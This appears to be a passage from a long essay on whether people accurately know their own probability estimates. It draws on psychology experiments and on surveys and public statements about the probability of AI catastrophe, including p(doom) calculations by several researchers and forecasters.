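The test's weakness is that it assumes a student's move depends on her credence and not on the number she has just stated. The students stated a probability and then chose a move in the same round, so a student who carelessly typed 62 might have chosen a move to match it. Her moves would then follow her reports even if her credence had been steady until she typed the number. The same pattern would be more convincing in moves that people make before anyone asks them for a number. Wolff and Folli asked for the choice first, and 68% of choices in their main experiment fitted the probabilities that people stated afterwards, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

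Wolff and Folli explain such results by comparing two ways of being at 50%. Everyone who thinks about a fair coin arrives at 50%. Someone betting on her favourite football team may say 60% while arguing with a colleague, then remember on the way home that a top scorer is injured and drop to 33%. Her estimates may average 50% over several days, but she won't give 50% each time. In their model, she has a range of probabilities in mind, some more prominent than others, and draws one whenever she needs a number. She draws once to make a choice and again to answer a question.

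Suppose 80% of her draws favour one team and 20% favour the other. Her bet and her stated probability will agree if both draws favour the same team, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. So they will conflict about a third of the time, even if each accurately reflects how likely she thought a win was at that moment. The model therefore explains some of the mismatch between words and choices without assuming that anyone is bad at introspection. It doesn't explain the systematic difference that Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found, because random draws wouldn't make people think more deeply when they state a probability than when they choose a move.

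Wolff and Folli say that they adopted this model after their main experiment surprised them. They had expected people to act more consistently when they had more information about earlier choices, but on average it made no difference. The later experiments are therefore better tests of the model. In the last one, people rated how certain they were of the probabilities they had just given, and those ratings helped to predict whether their choices would fit those probabilities. That experiment also shows how hard it is to use choices to check stated probabilities. Wolff and Folli had to exclude 30 of the 110 people because, in at least half of the rounds, they picked the box they had called *most* likely, which was the worst choice available. These people may have misunderstood the game, so their choices do not establish that they did not know their own credences.

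### Estimating a probability from five cases

In *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities* (2016), Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed that the brain judges how likely something is by generating examples, without storing or calculating probabilities. Someone who wonders whether a friend will be late remembers or imagines a few occasions and bases her answer on the share in which the friend is late. Examples that fit her experience come to mind more often, so a very large number of them would give a sensible probability, but people usually stop after a few.

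Suppose a researcher imagines five ways AI might turn out, each with a 10% chance of being a catastrophe. The share of catastrophes among the five can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, so it can't be 10%.

She also shouldn't say that catastrophe is impossible just because none of her five imagined futures contained one. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater added a correction for this in *The Bayesian Sampler* (2020). In a simple version, she adds one extra catastrophe and one extra good outcome to her count, so if she imagined *k* catastrophes, she answers (*k* + 1) ÷ 7.

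| Catastrophes among five futures | Share | Answer after correction | How often this happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% | 59% |
| 1 | 20% | 29% | 33% |
| 2 | 40% | 43% | 7% |
| 3 or more | 60% or more | 57% or more | 1% |

The corrected answers average 21%, more than twice the rate at which catastrophes come to her mind, because the correction pulls every answer towards the middle. Their standard deviation is about 10 percentage points. If she started afresh a week later, her answer would have a 54% chance of being different, although nothing about her or her evidence had changed.

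Real answers may be less scattered than this if examples are not independent. One imagined disaster tends to bring another to mind, so someone who answers twice in quick succession may draw on many of the same examples. This would explain why Vul and Pashler's participants gained more from a second guess made three weeks later than from one made immediately. It is less clear how well the theory applies to AI catastrophe. A person can remember many times when a friend was late, but she has to invent futures with advanced AI, and which ones she invents may depend on the last film she saw or colleague she talked to.

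In Wolff and Folli's model, the football fan draws a complete probability, such as 60%, whereas Sanborn and Chater's researcher draws individual futures and counts them. Both people produce the number when they need it and would find none if they looked inward beforehand. Sanborn and Chater's theory thus gives a possible mechanism for Gertler's worry that asking about an attitude can create it.

However, the researcher has a stable tendency to imagine catastrophes in a tenth of the futures she considers. If her credence is this tendency, it has been 10% all along and her answers are poor measurements of it. If her credence is the degree of confidence that guides her at a given moment, it changes from one occasion to the next. Philosophers could reasonably use the word either way. On the first use, she may be wrong about her credence even when she correctly describes how likely a catastrophe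 seems to her today.

### When 50% means "no idea"

Some stated probabilities are not estimates. Surveys that let people write any percentage often get a suspiciously large number of 50s. In *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that many of these come from the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty", which people use when they have no idea. Someone who writes 50% for this reason doesn't mean that they are equally confident in both outcomes. The US Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, has sometimes asked people who answered 50% whether they thought the two outcomes were equally likely or were just unsure, and many said they were just unsure.

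Someone with no idea how likely an event is might answer 50% every time she is asked. An experimenter who looked only at how much her answers varied would wrongly conclude that she had a settled credence. This could easily happen with AI catastrophe, since many people have never tried to estimate its probability.

People also round. A researcher who says 10% may mean anything from about 5% to 15%, and the top of that range is three times the bottom. Rounding may not lose much information about moderate probabilities. Nyarko and Schotter let players state probabilities to the nearest percentage point, and when Rutström and Wilcox rounded these to the nearest ten, the rounded numbers predicted the players' moves just as well. We can't assume the same for low probabilities, since rounding 4% to the nearest ten gives zero.

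Other people would rather not give a single number. In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (2022), Pamela Giustinelli, Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari asked older Americans without dementia how likely they were to develop it, and then whether each answer was exact, rounded or a stand-in for a range. Nearly half of the respondents had a range in mind, and almost a third of the others had rounded. On the usual form, which has room for one number, all of these people would have appeared to have a precise credence.

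Someone who says "between 5% and 20%" may have no exact credence to know, so giving a range doesn't necessarily show poor self-knowledge. She may also be describing how much her estimate changes when she thinks about the question at different times.

### Telling a noisy report from a fresh estimate

These experiments can be read as showing either that people have stable credences and report them with some error, or that they make up an estimate whenever they need one. Neither the amount of scatter in the answers nor their average can distinguish these readings, because both readings are compatible with any amount of scatter and can produce the same average. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed in 2014 that people estimate probabilities by counting events in memory and sometimes misclassify one. If a tenth of the cases in memory are catastrophes and a person misclassifies one case in seven,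 her answers will average (0.1 × 6/7) + (0.9 × 1/7), or 21%. The example with five imagined futures gives exactly the same average without any misclassification.

Varying how long people think would be more informative. In the example, someone who imagined 20 futures instead of five would give answers averaging 14% instead of 21%, and the standard deviation of those answers would fall from about 10 points to 6. If she were reading off a settled credence, extra time might make her answers more precise, but there would be no particular reason for their average to move towards 10%. The experimenter would have to make sure that she was only imagining more cases and not finding new arguments, which would be difficult with a subject like AI.

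Jackson suggests asking people how confident they are of something, and then whether they formed that degree of confidence during the task or merely introspected it. Nisbett and Wilson's work gives some reason to doubt their answers to the second question, since people who can't tell what influenced a judgement may not be able to tell whether they have just made it.

For the games in these experiments, the second reading seems more plausible. Participants are unlikely to have arrived at the laboratory with a settled credence about which of four boxes a stranger had picked, and their answers changed about as much as one would expect if they were making up estimates. The case is weaker for questions that people have considered for years. A researcher who has often told journalists that her probability of AI catastrophe is 10% will probably say 10% again next week.

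She might do this only because she remembers the number. To find out, an interviewer could ask questions she has no prepared answer to, such as how likely catastrophe is from the deliberate misuse of AI, how likely it is from loss of control over AI systems, and how likely it is that both happen. The sum of the first two answers, minus the third, should be no more than 10%. The interviewer would need to keep the question format the same, since format alone can change people's answers about extinction. If her new answers fit the 10% and stay much the same when the interviewer repeats the questions months later, she probably has a settled credence. If they imply 5% one month and 25% the next, her credence is not settled, even if she still says 10%.

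## Survey experiments on the probability of AI catastrophe

One way to test whether someone has a settled credence is to ask the same question twice. Another is to change the question in a way unrelated to how likely a catastrophe is. An answer that reports a settled credence should stay the same. In one survey of the public, the typical answer fell by a factor of 600,000 with such a change.

### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

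In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have a record of predicting near-term events accurately (Morris 2023, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*). The institute also put some of the tournament's questions to 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, according to a post Bridget Williams wrote with the institute.

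The graduates' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and of extinction caused by AI, 2%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes a follow-up in *#200* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris 2024). The institute went back to people from the same sample and showed them the probabilities of ten events, such as a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10,000,000). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

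| Who answered | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Graduates, giving a percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Graduates, shown examples and giving "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

Someone who gave the median answer both times put the probability of extinction caused by AI at 2% in one answer and 1 in 30 million in the other. The first figure makes extinction 6,000 times as likely as her own death by lightning, and the second makes it one hundredth as likely. She can't have had one credence throughout and reported it accurately both times.

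The ratio between the two risks changed much less. AI accounted for 40% of the extinction risk in the first pair of medians and 50% in the second. Medians can hide a lot of variation between people, but we would expect this pattern if the graduates had some idea of how the risks compared but very little idea of how large they were.

### Examples or odds

The follow-up changed two things at once, because it introduced examples and also replaced percentages with odds. To separate them, the institute would need answers for all four combinations, and for extinction caused by AI it has only two:

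| | Percentage | "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 2% | unknown |
| Examples of low probabilities | unknown | 1 in 30 million |

In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader proposed filling the gaps with two groups. One group would see the rare events as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%, and the other would see more common events, such as rolling a five, as odds.

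Asking for odds might in itself lower people's answers. Another commenter observed that people mostly see odds used for rare events, like winning the lottery, and percentages for events like elections. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive a 5% chance as smaller than the equivalent 1-in-20 chance. So people who want to convey a certain level of danger might give a smaller probability when they write it as odds. But it is hard to believe that this effect could shrink an answer by a factor of 600,000.

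The examples probably affected the answers more. The institute later repeated the exercise without the lowest probabilities on the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger accepts that a list of low probabilities will lower people's answers.

Examples can also raise an answer. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely a person in the United States is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning was 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. The example helped because she knew something about both lightning and allergies. People have much less relevant knowledge when they compare lightning with an AI catastrophe.

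By September 2024, the institute had not tried the new question on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected the question to affect them less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous, since if the experts' 3% fell by a factor of only a thousand, it would be about 1 in 33,000.

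Some people who think the risk is tiny will say so without prompting, as the answers to the tournament's own question show. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* lists the participants' forecasts as yearly risks. When these are converted into total risks up to 2100 and answers of exactly zero are left out, the middle 90% of the AI forecasts range from about one in a million to 37%.

### Different wordings for AI researchers

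Experiments on AI researchers have changed the wording of the question rather than the form in which they give the number. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed them four times, most recently in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the 2024 results were still to come, so the latest published figures are from 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports them.

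The 2023 survey randomly assigned each of its 2,778 respondents one of three questions about the probability of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for the question about "future AI advances" causing this, and adding "within the next 100 years" made no difference to the median. The median was 10% for the question about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it, the same as in 2022.

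The narrower event received the higher estimate, but it can't be more likely than the broader one, because if humanity dies out from failing to control advanced AI, then AI advances have caused its extinction. Perhaps the narrower question made extinction easier to imagine by describing a particular way it could happen. Each researcher saw only one version, so the survey doesn't show that any individual would have contradicted herself.

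The effect is also smaller than it looks from the medians. Because people tend to give round numbers, a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers differ. The means were 16.2% for "future AI advances" and 19.4% for "inability to control". Depending on the wording, 41% to 51% of the researchers answered 10% or higher.

AI Impacts also asked the researchers how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for everyone else. Grace uses this to argue that the overall median was not the result of worried researchers being more likely to take part. But it also suggests that many respondents formed their estimates when they were asked. The survey's example of "very little" thought was "I can't remember thinking about this."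 Someone who fits that description may already have been disposed to give a low answer, as most people are disposed to deny that there are bicycles on the moon, but is much less likely to have been disposed to say 5% rather than 1%.

Answers *should* change when the wording changes what the question is about. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median of 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. In the slow case, AI would remain a capable assistant, while in the rapid case it would match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' written explanations gave a sensible reason for the difference: faster progress leaves society less time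 to adapt. A researcher who tells one interviewer 2% and another 10% may therefore have a settled view and have understood the two questions differently.

### Before and after a talk

People should also change their answers when they hear a good new argument. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked a Harvard audience the same question before and after about an hour of talk and discussion. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that sufficiently advanced AI would threaten humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

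People answered the AI researchers' question about "future AI advances" by choosing one of seven probability ranges, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Of the 89 who answered both times, 29 chose a higher range afterwards, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, counting each answer as the midpoint of its range.

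How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 |

Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, so the −4 means little. We would expect the general pattern if people who know the subject have more settled credences. But they may also have changed their answers less because they had heard the arguments before.

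Kestin and Soares think people really did change their minds, partly because those whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident in them. They acknowledge that some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the poll was anonymous. A second audience, polled before and after an unrelated talk, would have helped.

These changes can't be compared in size with the drop in the graduates' answers, because the form could not have recorded that drop. Its lowest range was "under 5%", so someone who moved from 2% to 1 in 30 million would have ticked the same box twice. The form may also have pushed answers up. Six of its seven ranges were above 5%, and the middle one was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which would suit anyone with no idea. Kestin and Soares list the ranges among several possible reasons why this audience started at about 50% when the AI researchers' median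 was 5%. The most obvious reason is that people who go to hear such a talk are often worried already.

### No credence, no number or a new credence

Suppose one of the graduates answered 2% and later 1 in 30 million. One explanation is that she had no credence in an AI catastrophe before she was asked, and both times made up an answer from whatever came to mind. If so, her answers should rise or fall with whatever examples she is given. They should also vary from month to month when the question stays the same, unless she remembers what she said. Even if an interviewer avoided numbers and asked whether AI is more likely to wipe out humanity by 2100 than lightning is to kill her, her answer should depend on which questions came before.

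But she might have had a credence all along and been unable to put it into numbers. In that case, whichever form she had filled in first, she should give the same answer to the lightning question and make the same choices, such as how much public money to spend on preventing a catastrophe. Karger suggests that the people who picked the lowest number on the list may just have been trying to say that the risk was very low. If so, the list changed their number without changing their opinion. He also recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction, and then put the chance at about 15%. Rodriguez did not find this figure optimistic. Khan may have known her own attitude well but given a number that didn't fit it.

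Finally, the questions may have changed the graduate's credence. Perhaps she thought the chance was about 2%, learned how rare death by lightning is, and concluded that extinction must be even less likely. In that case, if someone asked her for a percentage a month later, without the list, she should still say something far below 2%, and she should be less willing to pay for precautions. The original question could also have changed her credence. Morris writes that people tend to ignore very unlikely events until someone asks about them, and then give them too much weight. The graduate's credence might have been close to zero until the survey made her think about extinction.

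Grace gives a reason to doubt that examples of rare events have a lasting effect. People who think about AI risk for years will come across such examples, so if these tended to lower credences permanently, the researchers who had thought most about the subject should have given the lowest answers. Their answers were instead similar to other people's or somewhat higher. This is suggestive, but those researchers had presumably also heard more arguments that AI is dangerous, and some may have studied the subject because they were already worried.

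She also doubts that researchers who say 5% mean something tiny. Someone whose real guess was 0.0001%, and who felt she should enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1. And if 5% meant less than 1%, she asks, would 10% mean less than 2%? Many researchers gave answers well above 5%, and it would be strange if those were also confused attempts to write tiny numbers. This is a good argument against the idea that researchers had a definite, tiny credence and wrote it down wrongly. It is weaker against the idea that some had no definite credence and used the percentage scale as Khan seems to have used it, with 5 or 15 meaning "low".

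That seems the most likely account of many of the graduates too. They thought an AI catastrophe was unlikely, and nothing in their minds settled whether that meant one chance in fifty or one in many millions. Whether to say that such a person has a credence depends on other facts about her. With a world population of 8 billion, a 2% chance of extinction means an average of 160 million deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. If she would support the same costly precautions whichever form she had filled in, her choices would fit one of these figures better than the other, though they would also depend on how much she cares about humanity's survival. Karger says the institute doesn't know whether people's views about what to do change with the form of the question.

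Testing different kinds of people would also help. Superforecasters are good with small probabilities, but many had not studied AI before the tournament. Many AI researchers have thought about AI for years but never practised forecasting. If the graduates' trouble was with numbers, the new form of the question should have little effect on the superforecasters. If the trouble was that they had no view, the new form should have little effect on researchers with long-held opinions, even those who are bad at probabilities.

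Experiments on how to ask for low probabilities mostly don't test whether people accurately report the credences they already have. Karger describes one, led by Pavel Atanasov, that uses events with known frequencies to find which form of question gives the most accurate forecasts. But a form can improve forecasts by changing what people think, as the lightning figure did for Rodriguez. Her answer would then be a better estimate of the risk but a worse report of the credence she had before.

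For studying self-knowledge, it is more useful to check whether the same person's answers to two forms of a question are consistent. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used a design that could show this in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, in which 1,147 people forecast quantities on various topics. In one form, people estimated how likely a quantity was to fall above or below a given value, and in the other they were given a probability and estimated the value. Each person answered two sets of questions in the first survey and again in the fifth, with the forms swapped. To get past a researcher's rehearsed "10%", an interviewer could likewise ask her in what year the chance that AI will have caused a catastrophe reaches 10%.

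## How people who state a probability of AI catastrophe arrive at it

An interviewer can also ask the researcher where her 10% came from. Several people have publicly explained how they arrived at such a probability, some at length. A person may have *found* her number by noticing how worried she already was and putting a figure on it. She may have *computed* it from other estimates or *borrowed* it from people she trusts. Or she may have *negotiated* it by compromising with someone else or between two conflicting estimates of her own.

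Nisbett and Wilson's experiments showed that people's explanations of how they reached a judgement are often guesses, which is a reason to read these accounts carefully. But readers can check a person's arithmetic if she publishes it, and they can compare her memory with her earlier answers if she has answered more than once.

### Numbers that change from day to day

In 2023, Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, published a 22% probability of an AI takeover. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

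He warned readers that he gives different numbers on different days, perhaps 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having considered new evidence in between. He called the numbers "just an imprecise quantification of my belief that changes from day to day". This could mean that his belief changes, or that it stays the same and he quantifies it differently each time. Either way, the variation is large, since the odds at 66% (about 2 to 1) are four times the odds at 33% (about 1 to 2). If his 22% were the middle of an equally wide range of odds, he would say anything from 12% to 36%.

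A commenter asked Christiano whether he was sampling from a distribution around a "true" latent credence, and suggested that he report the average instead. Friedman and Ward tried to answer a similar question about their students, but Christiano's post doesn't answer it. His replies to other readers suggest that on some questions he had no more precise view to report. He told one that his views weren't precise enough to separate a takeover within ten years from a takeover at any time. He told another that he wasn't sure exactly what his view was on how far the death of most humans would coincide with extinction.

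Christiano seems to have arrived at his numbers mostly by introspection. He said they were meant to communicate what he believes and did not come from a calibrated model. But he got his 22% probability of AI takeover by adding 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by AI that those systems build.

Another researcher computed his own figures in reply. He thought it 60% likely that people would solve the problem of controlling AI before AI could take over the world, and 40% likely that the takeover would come first. He allowed 10% for catastrophic misuse and set aside 33% for futures that fit none of his categories. This gives a takeover a probability of 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 24%. Misuse adds 0.67 × 0.1, or about 7%, for a total "doom" probability of 31%. He noticed that many of his numbers were close to Christiano's and guessed that this mostly showed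 how uninformative such numbers are. But he had read Christiano's numbers first, and they may have influenced his more than he realised. The students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment could not tell how much one person's behaviour had influenced their estimates.

### A product that seemed too high

Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, has given the fullest record of someone working out a probability of catastrophe. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's why*, Robins (2025) started from eleven claims that Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, calls the "Doom Train". Most of them, such as the claim that human-level AI isn't coming soon, would be reasons to expect no catastrophe. Robins estimated how likely each claim was and multiplied together the chances that the relevant ones were false. Some of his inputs were guesses, such as his 80% for a good future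 once people have solved the control problem, which he said was based on "nothing but vibes".

He then multiplied the product by three adjustments: 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters expected humanity to be fine, and 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials seemed unworried. Together they reduce any number to 9% of its size. He has since revised his estimate several times:

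| When | Product of the steps | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, first version | 30.63% | × 0.09 | 2.76% |
| June 2025, revised | 37.5% | × 0.09 | 3.38% |
| 2025, at the end of a debate with Shapira | about 38% | × 0.224 | 8% |
| 2026 | 42.22% | averaged with the superforecasters' 0.88% | 17.42% |

Robins has given two explanations for the adjustments. During the debate, which Shapira published as *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira told him to close his eyes and answer from intuition. He answered 3%, the same as his calculated figure. He could see why this might look like motivated reasoning, but said his intuition was 3% because he had already been thinking along the lines of the three adjustments. A year later, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, Robins (2026) wrote that he had made the adjustments because 37.5% "seemed far too high".

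A commenter on the first version guessed that Robins would have picked different adjustments if the product had come out differently. He left the adjustments alone when the product rose from 30.63% to 37.5%, which is a little evidence against this. But he also wrote that he believed the risk was between 1% and 5% before he began, and his first result fell in the middle of that range.

Robins needed something to compare 37.5% with to judge that it was too high. He may have had a rough credence all along and used it to check the calculation. If so, people who can't state their credence might be able to narrow it down by rejecting figures that seem wrong. But Robins also knew that the superforecasters' figures were tiny, and 37.5% may have seemed too high only because it was so far from theirs. In that case, his sense of what was reasonable came partly from them. They were also an unusual group.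 Their average in the study he relied on was 0.12%, and a commenter pointed out that the study's organisers had deliberately recruited forecasters who were sceptical about AI risk.

Robins negotiated the 8% with Shapira, who challenged each adjustment and read out warnings from former national security officials who had endorsed a book about extinction from AI. Robins conceded several times and ended with adjustments of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7. He then said that his gut feeling was "still" about 5%, even before considering anything they had just discussed, though half an hour earlier it had been 3%. The gap is small and he was speaking loosely, but he made the same kind of mistake as the students who changed sides on busing and then said they had held their new opinion all along.

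Another problem is that he called the adjustments Bayes factors but multiplied the probability by them instead of the odds. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely some evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and it should multiply the claim's odds. The odds for 37.5% are 0.6 to 1, and multiplying them by 0.09 gives 0.054 to 1, or 5.1%. The same correction raises the 8% to nearly 12%.

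By 2026 Robins considered the method "completely wrong" and had replaced it with a weighted average, in which the superforecasters' estimate counted for 60% and his own for 40%. He called the 60% weight largely arbitrary and said he could have combined the estimates logarithmically instead. The new method gave 17.42%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights would have given 4.9%, and the old method would have given 3.8%. He acknowledges that most of the increase came from the new method rather than from anything he had learned about AI.

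A calculation can therefore be completely explicit without showing what its author's credence is. Robins might have accepted 4.9% as readily as 17.42%. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* describes a tool that lets anyone do similar calculations. Users set a probability for each way that AI might threaten people and see how the total changes with their assumptions. A user who is surprised to learn that her assumptions imply 40% has discovered something about herself. If she then adjusts the inputs until the total looks right, the result is just the probability she already had in mind.

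### A gut less worried than the argument

In 2025, Robins' intuition more or less agreed with his calculation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a long conflict between his intuition and his reasoning in a 2023 essay. When he worked on AI risk in the late 2010s, the arguments convinced him intellectually, but he still expected at a gut level that normal life would continue. He remembered looking at a church and wondering whether he was supposed to imagine robots tearing it apart.

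Carlsmith at first took his lack of gut-level alarm as a sign that something might be wrong with the arguments. He later gave it less weight, partly because his gut feelings had responded so oddly to evidence. In 2023, researchers put 25 AI characters in a simulated village, where the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. Seeing a picture of the village made it feel more likely to Carlsmith that he was living in a simulation. Yet a year earlier he would have said that software like this was very likely to appear, so the picture should hardly have changed his mind. He also compared his lack of alarm to the way people know they will die but often don't feel it until a doctor shows them the scans.

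He illustrated how distance in time can affect an estimate with the example of someone who is 80% sure that a future AI system will be "scary smart". While the system is still far off, she puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which averages to 18%. If she met such a system, she would be frightened and raise the 20% to 50%. If she had anticipated that reaction, her answer today would have been (0.8 × 50%) + (0.2 × 10%), or 42%. She could therefore give either 18% or 42% on the same evidence, depending on how vividly she imagined the future.

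Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would by then have built the kind of advanced AI that could cause one. From these he calculated a risk of about 7.7% if people did build it. When he imagined facing such machines, he expected to be much more scared than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. Predicting his own feelings is a sensible way to improve his forecast if he trusts his future judgement. It is less useful for finding out what he believed in 2021, when he may have reported his credence quite accurately. He judged the 5% too low, but did not conclude that he had misreported it.

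Since then his concern has varied. On some days he couldn't see how things would go well, and on others he had trouble remembering what the argument was. Katja Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, and that the probability they give depends on which part. This resembles Sanborn and Chater's theory that people judge probabilities from the few examples that happen to come to mind.

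Other people start with a feeling and look for the reasons afterwards. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) tried to explain why he felt uneasy about estimates as high as 80%. He listed as one of the essay's weaknesses the danger that putting a view into words leads to rationalisation. A later post, *My AI vibes are shifting*, gives reasons for worrying less than before. A reader replied that it wasn't clear why those reasons should lower the author's estimate from 5% to 1%. The author may have weighed them in a way the post did not explain, or the estimate may have followed the change in mood.

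### Declining to give a number

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about extinction from AI, wishes people would stop asking for p(doom). The forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his reasons. One is that such numbers are rough log-odds, and "it may do violence to your own mind" to make it express its intuitions in those terms. He says he doesn't force his own mind to think that way. He also complains that people with the same number can have wildly different ideas of how things work, and that the number has become a social label, like an astrological sign.

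When another user blamed one of Yudkowsky's essays for the fashion for p(doom), he replied that the essay was about fighting for *changes* in log-odds and never tried to give an absolute number. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so every doubling of the odds is a step of the same size. Going from 1 in 100 to about 2 in 100 is as big a step as going from even odds to 2 to 1. His position is coherent, because someone might be able to tell that a treaty would double humanity's odds of survival without having any idea whether the probability would rise from 1% to about 2% or from 10% to about 18%.

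Yudkowsky's refusal to give a number isn't evidence that he has no credence. One commenter called him overconfident on this topic, and his readers would not guess that he is at 5%. He presumably knows that his credence in catastrophe is high and thinks that a number would add something false. If he is right, asking for a number could distort a view that was clear enough without one. But Carlsmith had to write down 5% and 65% before he noticed that his estimates did not match his expectations. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore more persuasive against giving numbers on demand than against using them privately to look for inconsistencies. Another commenter described using them cautiously, paying attention to a number only if he keeps getting roughly the same one when he tries again.

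The same post reports that Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, declined to answer an interviewer because he was "not particularly confident in my answer". He added that the custom of asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. His wording suggests that he had an answer but doubted its worth, rather than that he looked for one and found nothing.

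According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all (if the worst fears come true)* (2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the risk at 10% to 20% and says that anyone who gives such an estimate is making "a wild guess" and reporting their "gut feeling". These descriptions differ, because Hinton can accurately report a steady gut feeling if he has one, even if it is a poor forecast, whereas someone making a wild guess may not be reporting anything. Yann LeCun said that any number would be a wild guess, and instead said that an AI catastrophe was a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

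A forum author who argued against p(doom) in 2026 wrote that his own probability of doom is 100% in the sense that he always fails to tell a concrete story in which superintelligent AI goes well without assuming some mysterious breakthrough. His probability is a lot lower once he allows for his own ignorance, but he wouldn't say how much lower without knowing what "doom" meant. He wants anyone averaging people's opinions to use the 100%, because the lower figure already takes other people's views into account.

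He explains why with an example in which people guess the number of beans in a jar. One person guesses 1,000. An expert is about to write 5,000, but sees the first guess and writes 3,000 instead. The two guesses now average 2,000, but would have averaged 3,000 if the expert had not looked. The expert may sincerely think that 3,000 is the best estimate. Likewise, a probability that someone borrows from other people can be her real credence and still add little to what we already knew from them.

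### Ada's two views

Suppose Ada, who works on AI, takes two views seriously. If the first is right, highly capable AI is so hard to control that the risk of catastrophe is 80%. If the second is right, engineers will fix the problems as they arise, and the risk is 2%. She thinks the first view has a 20% chance of being right and the second an 80% chance. Her weighted average for the risk of catastrophe is (0.2 × 80%) + (0.8 × 2%), or 17.6%.

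If she gave the pessimistic view 30%, the average would be 25.4%. Each additional percentage point of weight adds 0.78 points to the risk. If she can say only that the pessimists have a 20% to 30% chance of being right, she can narrow the risk only to about 18% to 25%.

Whether she can learn her credence by considering the world depends on how she arrived at the weights she gives the two views. If she has compared the arguments and thinks the evidence supports the optimistic view four times as strongly as the other, then everything in her calculation is about AI, engineers and evidence. She can conclude that a catastrophe is about 17.6% likely without examining her own mind. This will also be her credence, unless she is like the roulette gambler, whose confidence differs from his own judgement of the evidence.

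Ada may instead think that the evidence settles which view is right, although she can't tell which. Like Callum with the scans, she can then say only that the evidence makes a catastrophe either 80% or 2% likely, and neither figure is how confident she is. She can still reach 17.6% if the weights of 20% and 80% are her credences in the two views, but then she must already know those credences.

Ada might also not recognise 17.6% as her own estimate. Another forum author imagines a cosmologist who is asked how likely it is that our world is a simulation that someone will shut down. He has no idea, so he spreads his confidence evenly over a hundred ranges, from 10% to 100% down to nearly one in 10<sup>100</sup>, with 1% on each. A journalist takes the average and reports that he predicts a 1 in 230 chance. The cosmologist is horrified, since his middle estimate was one in 10<sup>50</sup>. But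 nearly all of the average comes from the 1% he gave the highest range, and if he meant that 1%, he is committed to the result. More likely, he never had the weights he wrote down. Similarly, if 17.6% strikes Ada as absurdly high, she has reason to doubt that she really gives the pessimists a 20% chance.

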